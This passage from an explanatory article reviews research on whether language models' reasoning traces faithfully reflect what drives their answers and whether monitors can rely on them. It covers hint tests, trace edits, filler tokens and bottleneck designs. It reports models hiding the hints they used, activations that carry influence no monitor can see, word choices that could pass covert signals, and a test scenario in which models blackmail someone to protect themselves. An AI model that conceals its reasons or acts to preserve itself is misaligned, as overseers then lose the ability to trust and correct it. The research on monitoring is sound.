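| Causal dependence | The planner sends "Option 2", and the writer offers the flight with that number. | The entry doesn't describe how the planner chose, and the monitor can't detect a promotion from it. |
| Faithfulness | A separate tool writes an accurate account of the planner's calculation. It runs to thousands of pages, and no module reads it. | Editing the account would change nothing, and the monitor can't find the promotion in it. |
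| Monitorability | The database logs a billing code whenever a promotion has raised a flight's ranking. No module reads the code. | The code doesn't affect the message or describe how the assistant compared the flights. |

*Bypass Observation* (2026) compares text like the separate tool's account to the subtitles of a film, which someone could rewrite without altering the film itself. The account can still be accurate, but researchers can't check this by editing it and seeing whether the output changes, as they can with a trace that the model reads.

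People can learn little about an explanation's faithfulness from how convincing it is. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but doesn't reflect the model's reasoning, the judge may rely on it in a decision with serious legal consequences. They suggest that this may be the worst case, since an implausible explanation would at least make the judge cautious. People's opinions of an explanation can't establish whether it is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation.

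A useful explanation may not be faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words that supposedly led a model to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would get better at deciding which answers to trust, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's decision.

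Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They would prefer that researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. A log might then be faithful enough for checking flight bookings but not medical diagnoses.

In a code-checking experiment, Li and colleagues found a direction in DeepSeek-14B's activations that was associated with identifying a security flaw in its trace. Suppressing this direction changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 tasks, while suppressing random directions changed it on 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that what the model wrote about flaws was connected to its verdicts. The jury of AI monitors still graded the model's analyses badly, so better evidence of faithfulness would not have fixed the monitoring.

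### Dots that improve the answer

Text can also affect an output without describing anything. Buckner's example of dots comes from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), which trained a small transformer with 34 million weights on two artificial problems. In one, called 3SUM, the model gets a list of numbers and has to determine whether it contains three whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For example, 172, 433 and 505 qualify, because each column adds up to 10. Half of the training examples included the sums of pairs between the problem and the answer, and the other half had dots there instead.

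In the other problem, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count the pairs that add up to zero, but every digit has been shifted, and the shift is given only at the end of the list. The filler for this problem was dots mixed with a copy of the input.

| Problem | Written-out steps | Filler | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 12 numbers | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 2SUM-Transform | 95.1% | 93.6% | 78.7% |

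The 66% is close to what guessing would score, even though the model that answered immediately got five times as much training. With only six numbers in the list, the model could solve 3SUM without the dots. On 2SUM-Transform, always giving the most common answer would score 63%. The models' scores are the best of five runs, which varied considerably.

Dots help because the network computes a set of activations at every position, whatever token is there, so it can add a different pair of numbers at each dot, all at the same time. The next layer can check whether a third number completes each pair, and the final position can collect the results. To check that the model was using the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze all but its last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original dots.

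The answer therefore depends on the dots being there, but every problem has the same kind of dots, so a reader can't learn anything about a particular answer from them. The relevant information travels through the activations at the dots' positions, bypassing the logged text. If researchers delete a log and accuracy falls, they can't conclude that the model was using the meaning of the words, because it may only have lost room to compute. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests checking that the same amount of extra computation, without the meaningful text, doesn't produce the same gain. Changing a relevant step should also change the answer in a predictable way.

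The small model needed specific training to use the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it scored about 71% on lists of 14 numbers, no better than when it answered immediately. It also made little use of dots after training on traces in which later steps depended on earlier results. Their theoretical analysis suggests a more lasting limit, because dots allow more work in parallel but can't replace a long series of steps that each need the previous result.

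Some larger models now benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler between the question and the answer for two open models. The filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on systems of equations from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on a task about letters but nothing on addition.

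Brauer and colleagues also copied the activations at the dots from one problem into another. On the equations, this changed the model's answer in about 35% of cases. In 6%, the model gave the answer to the problem that the activations came from. The visible text was identical before and after the swap, so no monitor reading it could have detected the difference.

### Correct answers after invalid steps

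Text that looks like reasoning can mislead a reader more than a row of dots can. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 124 million weights on artificial school mathematics problems from a generator called iGSM. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check that every trace defines each quantity before using it, uses the right quantities at each step, does the arithmetic correctly, and ends with the quantity in the question.

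In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To find the number of organs in a manatee, the model should add 18 to the number of glands. If it adds 18 to the number of manatees, it gets the same result, but the step is invalid.

The training examples contained only valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. Puduppully and colleagues then tested the model on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, including levels harder than any in the training examples.

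| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Of the 750 invalid traces at the hardest level, 384 were properly written and had correct arithmetic. The program rejected these only when it compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantities. A monitor who checked the arithmetic but not where the numbers came from would have accepted all 384.

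An invalid trace may still be faithful. If the model did add the manatees instead of the glands, the trace accurately records a mistake that didn't make the answer wrong. The model may also have found the answer without using the trace, or by luck. The problems use remainders after division by 23, and always answering zero would score about 15%. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and we can't tell from their results which of these happened.

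Other models were trained on damaged traces to test whether invalid text could be useful. One model learned from traces that belonged to different problems. It answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly without ever writing a valid trace. This isn't evidence that the borrowed text helped, because a model trained to answer with no trace scored 88%. Most of its successes were on short problems, and its score fell to 20% on problems with 15 operations.

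Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces after shuffling the tokens in the first 30% of each trace's sentences. The model scored 75% on problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for the model with no trace, even though none of its traces passed the checks. Much of the text was still readable, and scrambling all of it lowered the score to 5%. The comparison is between separately trained models, so it shows that a partly unreadable trace can be useful, but not which of its entries any particular answer depended on.

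## How is the connection tested, and what have the tests found?

Researchers have to experiment on the model that produced an answer to find out what that answer depended on. They can add something to the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it, or alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. They can also test whether the trace helps an observer predict the model's other answers, or search the activations for the point at which the answer became fixed. Each method misses some failures, and several early results look weaker now that researchers have examined the methods.

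### Planting a hint in the question

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. Because they added the hint themselves, they have one known fact about the process to compare with the trace.

Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models then often chose the option in that position for a new question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The traces gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

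In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length. The hints included the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, an answer in the question's metadata, and a piece of code that appeared to be the grader. According to Barez and colleagues, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

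These percentages describe groups of answers. Suppose a model chooses option B 10 times in 100 without a hint and 50 times in 100 with one. The hint must have influenced at least 40 of those 50 answers. If only 15 of the traces mention the hint, at least 25 omit it even though it affected the answer. Nobody can tell which of the 35 traces that don't mention the hint these are, because the model might have chosen B anyway in up to 10 cases.

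The calculation needs a good estimate of what the model would do without the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that a model can guess the right option in a multiple-choice test, or solve a question on the second attempt after failing on the first. If the hint was correct, researchers may then conclude that it led to an answer the model found by itself, and count an accurate trace as unfaithful because it doesn't mention the hint.

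Researchers also have to decide how to treat answers that don't change. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67–76% of cases, and many failed to mention the hint in those cases too. The study calls this omission hidden unfaithfulness. That label seems harsh if the model disregarded the hint, since it then had no influence to report, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the hint had no effect. Bürger and colleagues argue that such experiments rarely provide reliable examples of answers free from influence, which makes it hard to measure a monitor's false alarms.

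### Do newer models still hide the hints they use?

In 2025 Anthropic began to doubt that hint tests still worked, because its newer models seemed to ignore the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, which states that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." METR had a similar problem with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ignored many of METR's clues more than 85% of the time.

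When researchers repeated the test on thirty models, including several from 2026, every model still followed wrong hints some of the time. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones in the original study, but much more often than Anthropic had suggested. All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, but the researchers could read only summaries of their traces, and the summaries may have left out some mentions.

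The repeat also failed to reproduce the original figures for DeepSeek-R1. Part of the difference may come from the AI judge that decided whether each trace acknowledged the hint. Claude Opus 4.8 judged R1's traces far more faithful than the 2025 study had reported, while the older Claude 3 Opus's judgments of the same traces gave a figure close to the published one. The two judges often disagreed about whether a model had relied on a hint or only cited it as confirmation of its own reasoning.

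Other results vary just as widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Young that found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). How developers had trained a model predicted its rate better than its size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, although the test used only hints that appealed to a user's or an expert's opinion. The often-quoted figure of one in four therefore applies to one model, one set of hints and one way of judging, not to AI systems in general.

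### Cutting, damaging and rewording the trace

A hint test can show that a trace omits an influence, but the rest of the trace may still have helped produce the answer. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces for each question, most of them only three to six sentences long.

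In one test, researchers cut each trace short after every sentence and made the model answer from what remained. If the answer matched the one it gave with the full trace, the model hadn't needed the remaining sentences to reach it. In a separate test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued the trace from there. For example, one question asked what share of a fictional population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The correct answer was 7.2%. After the 24% in the trace was changed to 20%, the model evidently used the altered number, because it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and then chose 4.67%.

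The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The two scores are roughly the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or damaged the trace. A score of 0 would mean the answer never changed.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
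| Logic from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied heavily on its traces for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without them. Relying on the traces did not always help much. They changed many answers on the logic questions but improved accuracy by only one point, and they made the model worse at text completion.

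Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the traces contained a code that people couldn't read, perhaps in the choice of words or punctuation. They had a second model, which hadn't seen the question, reword the trace. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the exact wording probably didn't carry much hidden information. Replacing the trace with dots didn't improve accuracy over answering without a trace, although some larger models have since learned to benefit from such filler.

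On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-weight model did. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. The measurement supports only the narrower claim that the larger model depended less on its trace. That model might still have described its reasoning accurately, even if it had less need to write it down.

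Edits are harder to interpret when a model can notice them. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of change to reasoning models' traces. The models usually recovered, often after expressing doubt, and larger models recovered more reliably. So if inserting a mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have read the trace and caught the error. Researchers would have to read what the model wrote next to tell which, and even that might not settle it, because a model can correct a mistake without saying so.

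### Rewriting a trace from one sentence onwards

Modern traces can run to hundreds of sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) propose a method for finding which ones matter. They stop a trace just before a sentence and have the model write the rest again 100 times, discarding any version that begins with a sentence of much the same meaning. They then have the model continue 100 times with the original sentence left in, and compare the final answers in the two groups. A large difference means that the sentence affected the final answer.

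They applied this to 20 traces of a model with 14 billion weights attempting hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, had more effect than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. When the researchers used the older method on the same traces, forcing an answer after each sentence, calculations appeared to matter most.

The methods disagree because they measure different things. One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially works towards 20, four for each digit, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three. In a hypothetical trace, the model might decide to check the leading digit and then subtract one from 20. If it were forced to answer before subtracting, it would still be wrong, so the subtraction would look decisive. But once the model had decided to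 check, it would almost certainly have done the subtraction. Rewriting the trace from the decision onwards would therefore identify the decision as the important step.

A deleted idea can also come back a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote traces repeatedly until the idea stayed out, and counted the attempts. In their test scenario, a model could blackmail someone by threatening to expose an affair, apparently to protect itself. For each of four models, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and rewrote each sentence 100 times.

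Some of the traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These statements took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the models went on to blackmail. The effect was between 0.001 and 0.003 on a measure of the difference between two sets of outcomes, where 0 means no difference. Sentences that laid out the plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

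This experiment suggests that the statement about survival, which a monitor would naturally take as the motive, is often more like a justification added along the way. The result doesn't rule out a drive towards self-preservation, which could influence the plan through the activations whether or not the model writes it down.

### Why handwritten edits can mislead

Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting a thought about ethics or consequences, or a moment of doubt, to see whether it would deter the models from blackmail. Sentences that the researchers wrote themselves or copied from other traces had little effect on average. The effects were much larger when the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences and picked one with the desired meaning, and some of these thoughts stopped the blackmail completely.

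A handwritten sentence often doesn't fit what comes before it, and the model ignores it or quickly corrects it. In the blackmail scenario, the text around the insertion showed no reaction to 24.5% of handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of model-generated ones. Earlier studies that inserted text and found little change may therefore have underestimated how much models depend on their traces. Positive results are more reliable, because if an answer changes in the way an inserted number would predict, the model must have used that number.

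The same researchers studied traces that don't mention a hint in the prompt. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong option. For each question, they found a trace that ended in the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the opening sentences of that trace, and let it finish the reasoning 100 times.

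The model chose the suggested answer more often as it received more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. No single sentence revealed the bias. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and when to reconsider. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The professor's opinion thus influenced the answer through the trace without being described there, so a monitor that reads one such trace may find nothing wrong with any line.

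Comparing many traces can reveal a bias that a single trace does not. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job candidates whose CVs were identical except for names that suggested a different sex or ethnicity. The traces almost never mentioned sex or ethnicity. The researchers grouped similar sentences from 500 traces for each version and estimated which remarks made the model more likely to reject a candidate, such as that the candidate was overqualified. They then compared how often each remark appeared for different names, and the differences helped to explain the bias in the decisions. An employer with a large archive of logs could run the same comparison, but an individual applicant could not.

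### Predicting what the model will do next

A good explanation should help people predict the model's behaviour in similar cases. Researchers call this simulatability, and Mayne and colleagues measure it with pairs of questions. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a patient of a different age, once without the explanation and once with it. If age determined the decision and the explanation mentions this, the second guess should be more accurate.

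The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, they gain 4 of the 20 percentage points available, so the score is 20%. A score below zero means the explanation makes the predictions worse.

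Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of real records from seven datasets, mostly medical, financial and employment data. The records in each pair differed in at most two features. Five predictors made the guesses. Explanations improved accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave scores of 11% to 36.5%. These figures are for explanations addressed to users, but the researchers drew the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead.

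Any sensible discussion of the case might help a predictor, even one written by a model with no information about how the decision was made. To check this, the researchers also collected explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped the predictor more, even when the other model was stronger. This is some of the best evidence that models' explanations contain information about the models themselves.

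Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. But such cases did not mostly involve sensitive characteristics. When the task was to predict income, a change in education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex or race made no difference. The models seem to have had trouble explaining how they used the most relevant facts, which is different from concealing a prejudice.

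Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used the same method on the traces of three smaller models in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They point out that no explanation can make an inconsistent model fully predictable. If a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time, even the best possible predictor will be wrong 40% of the time. They asked the models each question ten times and estimated that the highest achievable scores were 64–73%. The traces scored between 29.8% and 38.4%, roughly half of what was possible.

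Their breakdown of these scores, however, shows that the trace made predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate on pairs where the model gave a different answer to the second case, while a perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10 points. The overall benefit must have come from pairs where the answer stayed the same. Someone checking for bias cares most about the pairs where the answer changed, because there a change in one detail flips the decision.

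### When has the model made up its mind?

A trace may also mislead readers about when the model settled on an answer, because models often keep writing afterward. In the experiment described earlier, Scalena and colleagues looked for this point by ending the trace after each sentence, adding the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and recording how confident the model was. They left out problems the model could solve without a trace, so easy questions alone don't explain their results.

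For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence on a set of mathematics problems was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This jump came 43–68% of the way through its traces on average, depending on the task, but only 13–23% of the way through for Google's Gemma 4. Before the jump, the models often held other answers with some confidence and then dropped them. Traces where this happened were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer, so the models were using the early reasoning to work out their answers.

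To test the later text, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on a set of competition problems.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged after errors before the jump | Answer unchanged after errors following the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors in the early part did much more damage, but the comparison was somewhat unequal. When the researchers damaged the early part, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to recover. When they damaged the later part, they left the correct early part in place. Even so, 28% of the answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong, so the answers still depended partly on that text.

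Scalena and colleagues call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. That term is slightly too strong for steps that check earlier work. Someone who adds up a bill again and gets the same total hasn't changed the answer, but would have if the first total had been wrong. These checks rarely altered the answer in the traces studied. To find out whether they could have, researchers would need traces in which the model had settled on a mistake.

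In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the activations from the model's intermediate layers at each step and ran them through the part of the model that normally turns the last layer's activations into token probabilities. They treated the model as settled once the correct answer's probability passed 30%, and the trace as having reached the answer once it appeared in the text.

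Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the trace and the model's internal preference agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 4.4% for one model on a planning task to 91.6% for another on general knowledge questions, and it depended more on the task than on the model. The researchers sorted the mismatches into overlapping types. In 58% of mismatches, the trace continued while the internal preference barely changed. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, which supports the view that the text was not needed.

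The 61.9% figure measures timing and depends on some rough definitions. The researchers tracked only the correct answer, so a model that was certain of a wrong one would count as undecided. A trace that listed the correct answer to a riddle, coffee beans, as one of three guesses would count as having reached the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* uses a stricter definition, under which a model has committed to an answer only if that answer remains correct at every later point tested.

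Li, Ma and colleagues found another limit of reading activations in their study of security flaws in code. They trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's activations whether its trace contained particular steps, such as following data through a program. The classifiers worked well, but so did others given only the words of the trace, so the activations may just have reflected text that the model had already read. The classifiers' success was therefore not evidence that the trace described how the model had reached its verdict.

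### Testing the tests

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had no independent way of knowing a model's real reasoning, so they couldn't say which of their tests deserved the most weight. Researchers have since built test cases in which they know at least part of that reasoning.

In one such experiment, METR collected mathematics problems with whole-number answers that the model had failed in all ten attempts, then added a clue to the answer. If the model then got the problem right, it must have used the clue, since the chance of guessing the number was tiny. Earlier hint tests couldn't rule out other explanations, so some of the answers they counted as influenced by an undisclosed hint may have been guesses, or answers the model worked out on a second attempt without using the hint.

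Even here, the researchers know only that the model used the clue, not how it used it or what else it considered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that cases with a known "ground truth" are tied to particular tasks and may not show how well a measure works elsewhere. It also warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on others. A developer who reports a single high score has shown only that the traces pass that test, not that they are faithful.

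### Do traces explain anything?

Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose every relevant cause. Current traces often fail this high standard. Besides the hint experiments, Barez and colleagues cite a geometry problem in which a model calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Following the written steps would have given the wrong answer, so the model must have obtained the 13 some other way.

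"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" raises the concern that people rely on reasoning traces as explanations without verifying them. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. The paper doesn't recommend abandoning traces, which help people communicate with models and check the models' work, but it recommends that researchers verify a trace by other means before anyone depends on it as an explanation.

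Part of their standard is hard to apply. They propose that a statement was irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite doesn't change the answer. But the answer could also stay the same because the model corrected the false statement or had the information from another source.

METR accepts that traces are often incomplete but disputes the conclusions drawn from this. It compares a trace to a scratchpad for tasks too long to do in a single pass. If a harmful plan is complicated enough to need the scratchpad, a monitor may be able to detect it even if the trace is not a faithful account of the model's reasoning. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* also accepts that traces don't always reflect a model's thinking, but argues that people take this to prove much more than it does.

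METR tested this with 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, while others hid it behind a calculation or a puzzle in an email. For each clue, the researchers measured how well a model could work it out without writing a trace. They examined 21,272 runs in which the model had needed its trace to use the clue. Only three had a trace that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for solving it.

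This result depends on what METR calls relaxed faithfulness, under which a trace can pass if it shows the calculation, even if it is false about where the idea came from. For example, if the clue was "7 + 8 * 2", a trace would pass if the model claimed to have dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then added 7. Under the stricter rule that a model must acknowledge using a clue, the models were unreliable even when the clues were hard.

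METR also gave another model the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the solver had used one. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of the runs without one. It did almost as well on clues so simple that the models could use them without writing anything. However, the runs with clues involved problems the model couldn't otherwise solve, while the runs without clues involved problems it had solved before, so some of the detector's success may have come from recognising hard problems. Testing a detector with no access to the traces would show how much.

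A false-alarm rate of 3.8% would also be a burden in ordinary use. If 50 of 10,000 runs were bad, as in the earlier example, only 12% of the detector's alarms would be correct. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them more likely to discuss the clues. Its results did hold up against a modest effort to prompt the models to disguise their reasoning.

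### An influence that needs no words of its own

Bürger and colleagues found a gap in the scratchpad argument. A model may need its trace to reach an answer but not to take account of a particular factor, such as the patient's age in their earlier example. They distinguish four levels, and the table shows how each applies to that example.

| Level | What the model needs the trace for | Example |
|---|---|---|
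| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make at once. |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must convert laboratory values in writing, but can take account of age in a single pass. |
| 2 | Reaching the answer, with the factor acting through the written work | Age slightly biases many of the steps. |
| 3 | Several passes in a row devoted mainly to the factor | The model has to reason at length about age. |

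The researchers then tested models on hard problems that the models had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a trace. For medical problems, they compared how often the model diagnosed each patient correctly with and without a certain detail, as in the example of the 50 answers above. On one medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

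Considering a patient's sex may be medically appropriate, since some diseases are more common in women or in men. But a doctor who read the trace couldn't judge whether the model had given it the right weight, or had used it at all. The models couldn't have reached the diagnosis without writing, so the trace wasn't a justification for an answer they already had. The patient's sex influenced them as they wrote, much as the professor's opinion did in the experiments by Macar and colleagues.

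The two sets of results are compatible. The model had to write out several steps to use METR's harder clues, which probably puts them at the highest level, where Bürger and colleagues also expect monitoring to work. The medical details could affect the output without such steps. The results therefore support relying on traces, with some care, to detect a scheme that a model has to work out in writing, but they give little support for treating a clean trace as evidence that a loan decision or diagnosis was unbiased.

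It is less clear whether other kinds of misbehaviour need written reasoning. METR expects planned sabotage to be complex enough to need the trace, which is plausible for a plan with many stages. But deciding to leave out one inconvenient fact might need no more writing than taking a patient's age into account. Developers would have to measure this for each behaviour and each model, because one model may have to work through a problem in writing that another can solve in a single pass.

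## Can a system be designed so that its log must matter?

Developers would have less to measure if a system could not produce its answer without using the log. They can try to build such a system with a bottleneck, a design in which the part that produces the output sees only the logged text. In the travel assistant, the writer would get the log entries but not the user's request or direct access to the database.

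A model that writes an ordinary reasoning trace can still draw on the question and its own activations when it answers, so the trace is not a bottleneck. To make it one, developers would have to copy the trace into a separate model that had never seen the question.

### What a bottleneck guarantees

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a hint made a model 40 percentage points more likely to choose option B even when the model had the unhinted log. With a bottleneck, this direct effect would be zero because the hint could affect the answer only through the log. If researchers changed the prompt but held the log fixed, the answering part would receive the same input.

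Information theory puts this as a limit. Let X be the input, T the log and Y the output. If the system produces Y from T alone, and any random choices it makes along the way have nothing to do with X, then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;T)

The mutual information between the input and the log, I(X;T), measures how much seeing the log reduces uncertainty about the input, on average. If the system computes its output from the log alone, someone who sees only the output can't learn more about the input than someone who reads the log. This is called the data processing inequality.

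Suppose the log recorded only whether the user wanted to leave before or after noon, which is at most one bit of information. The writer could then produce different messages for morning travellers and everyone else, but its messages could not depend on whether the user had asked for Lisbon or Rome. The assistant would be useless, which gives its designers a reason to make the log fuller. Without a bottleneck, the writer could look up the destination in the request, and people might not notice that the log lacked it.

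The inequality sets only an upper limit. A writer that ignored the log and sent every user the same message would satisfy it. The inequality also covers only information about this particular input, so a bottleneck would not stop the writer from drawing on its training to claim that the airline is rarely late. A bottleneck also doesn't show how the planner reached its decision, so the planner could still log a false reason for choosing a promoted flight.

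Designers also have to find every route by which information can reach the answering part, including easily overlooked ones. Dubois and colleagues mention a test of harmful behaviour in which error messages showed a folder path containing the word "benchmark". The path revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers discovered this only later.

### What wording can carry

The inequality counts all the information in the text, including information that a human reader would miss. For example, the planner might write "Choose the 11:40" for ordinary flights and "Select the 11:40" for promoted ones. A person would treat the two entries as the same. But if developers trained the planner and the writer together and rewarded them for bookings, the writer might learn to praise the flight whenever it read "select". A monitor would then miss the signal even though all of the information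 passed through the log.

Ordinary prose has plenty of room for this. If an entry has ten places where either of two words would do, it can be written in 1,024 ways that all mean much the same.

Designers could have another model reword each entry before the writer sees it. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording traces barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the phrasing of their 2023 model's traces held little hidden information. But a paraphrase keeps the facts that the planner included. In the experiments by Macar and colleagues, a professor's opinion influenced which facts a model recalled, and that influence could survive any accurate rewording.

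A stricter option is to replace prose with a form. If the planner could send only one of three flight numbers and one of four reason codes, it would have twelve possible messages, so each would carry less than four bits. The planner could still misuse a code, but a monitor could count how often each code appeared and compare those counts with the flights chosen. The drawback is that the planner couldn't pass on anything the designers hadn't foreseen, such as a user's fear of small aircraft.

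### Modules that do each other's work

The parts of a system may not do the work their labels suggest, even when the labels are clear. Researchers found this in neural module networks, which turn a question into a small program and run it with modules that are themselves neural networks. Given two photographs and the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program would find the dogs, pick out the black ones, and compare the number of black dogs with the total number of dogs.

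Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked whether the modules did these jobs. People marked the correct result of each step for 536 image examples and 215 text examples, and the researchers compared these with the modules' output. In the dog example, the system correctly answered "false", but its "find" module had missed a dog. The module had learned to do part of the filtering as well, so someone who read its result as a list of all the dogs would have been wrong.

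The modules had learned from the final answers alone, and many divisions of labour lead to the same answer. The information each module received affected how the work was divided. One version of the counting module had access to the photographs' visual features, so it could learn to do the finding and filtering itself, in which case training would do little to improve the earlier modules. Another version only added up the earlier modules' probabilities, so it couldn't take over their work, but it could count a dog twice if two of the system's boxes overlapped on it.

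Missing modules also made labels inaccurate. A question about the longest touchdown in a football report needs one module to find the touchdowns and another to pick the longest. Without the second, the "find" module has to do both jobs, so its label no longer fully describes what it does.

Subramanian and colleagues made intermediate results much more accurate by choosing simpler modules and training some of them directly on their own tasks, with what they describe as a minimal loss of accuracy in the final answers. The direct training required examples of correct intermediate results. People can supply these fairly easily for a module that finds dogs, but they may not agree on what is correct for a planner that weighs a dozen considerations.

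### Leaks in concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues (2020) built a stricter design, the concept bottleneck model. One network uses the raw data to score each concept on a named list, and a second network makes the prediction from those scores alone. For example, the first might use motion-sensor readings to score "increased tremors", and the second might use that score to predict Parkinson's disease. A doctor can read the scores and change one to see how the prediction changes.

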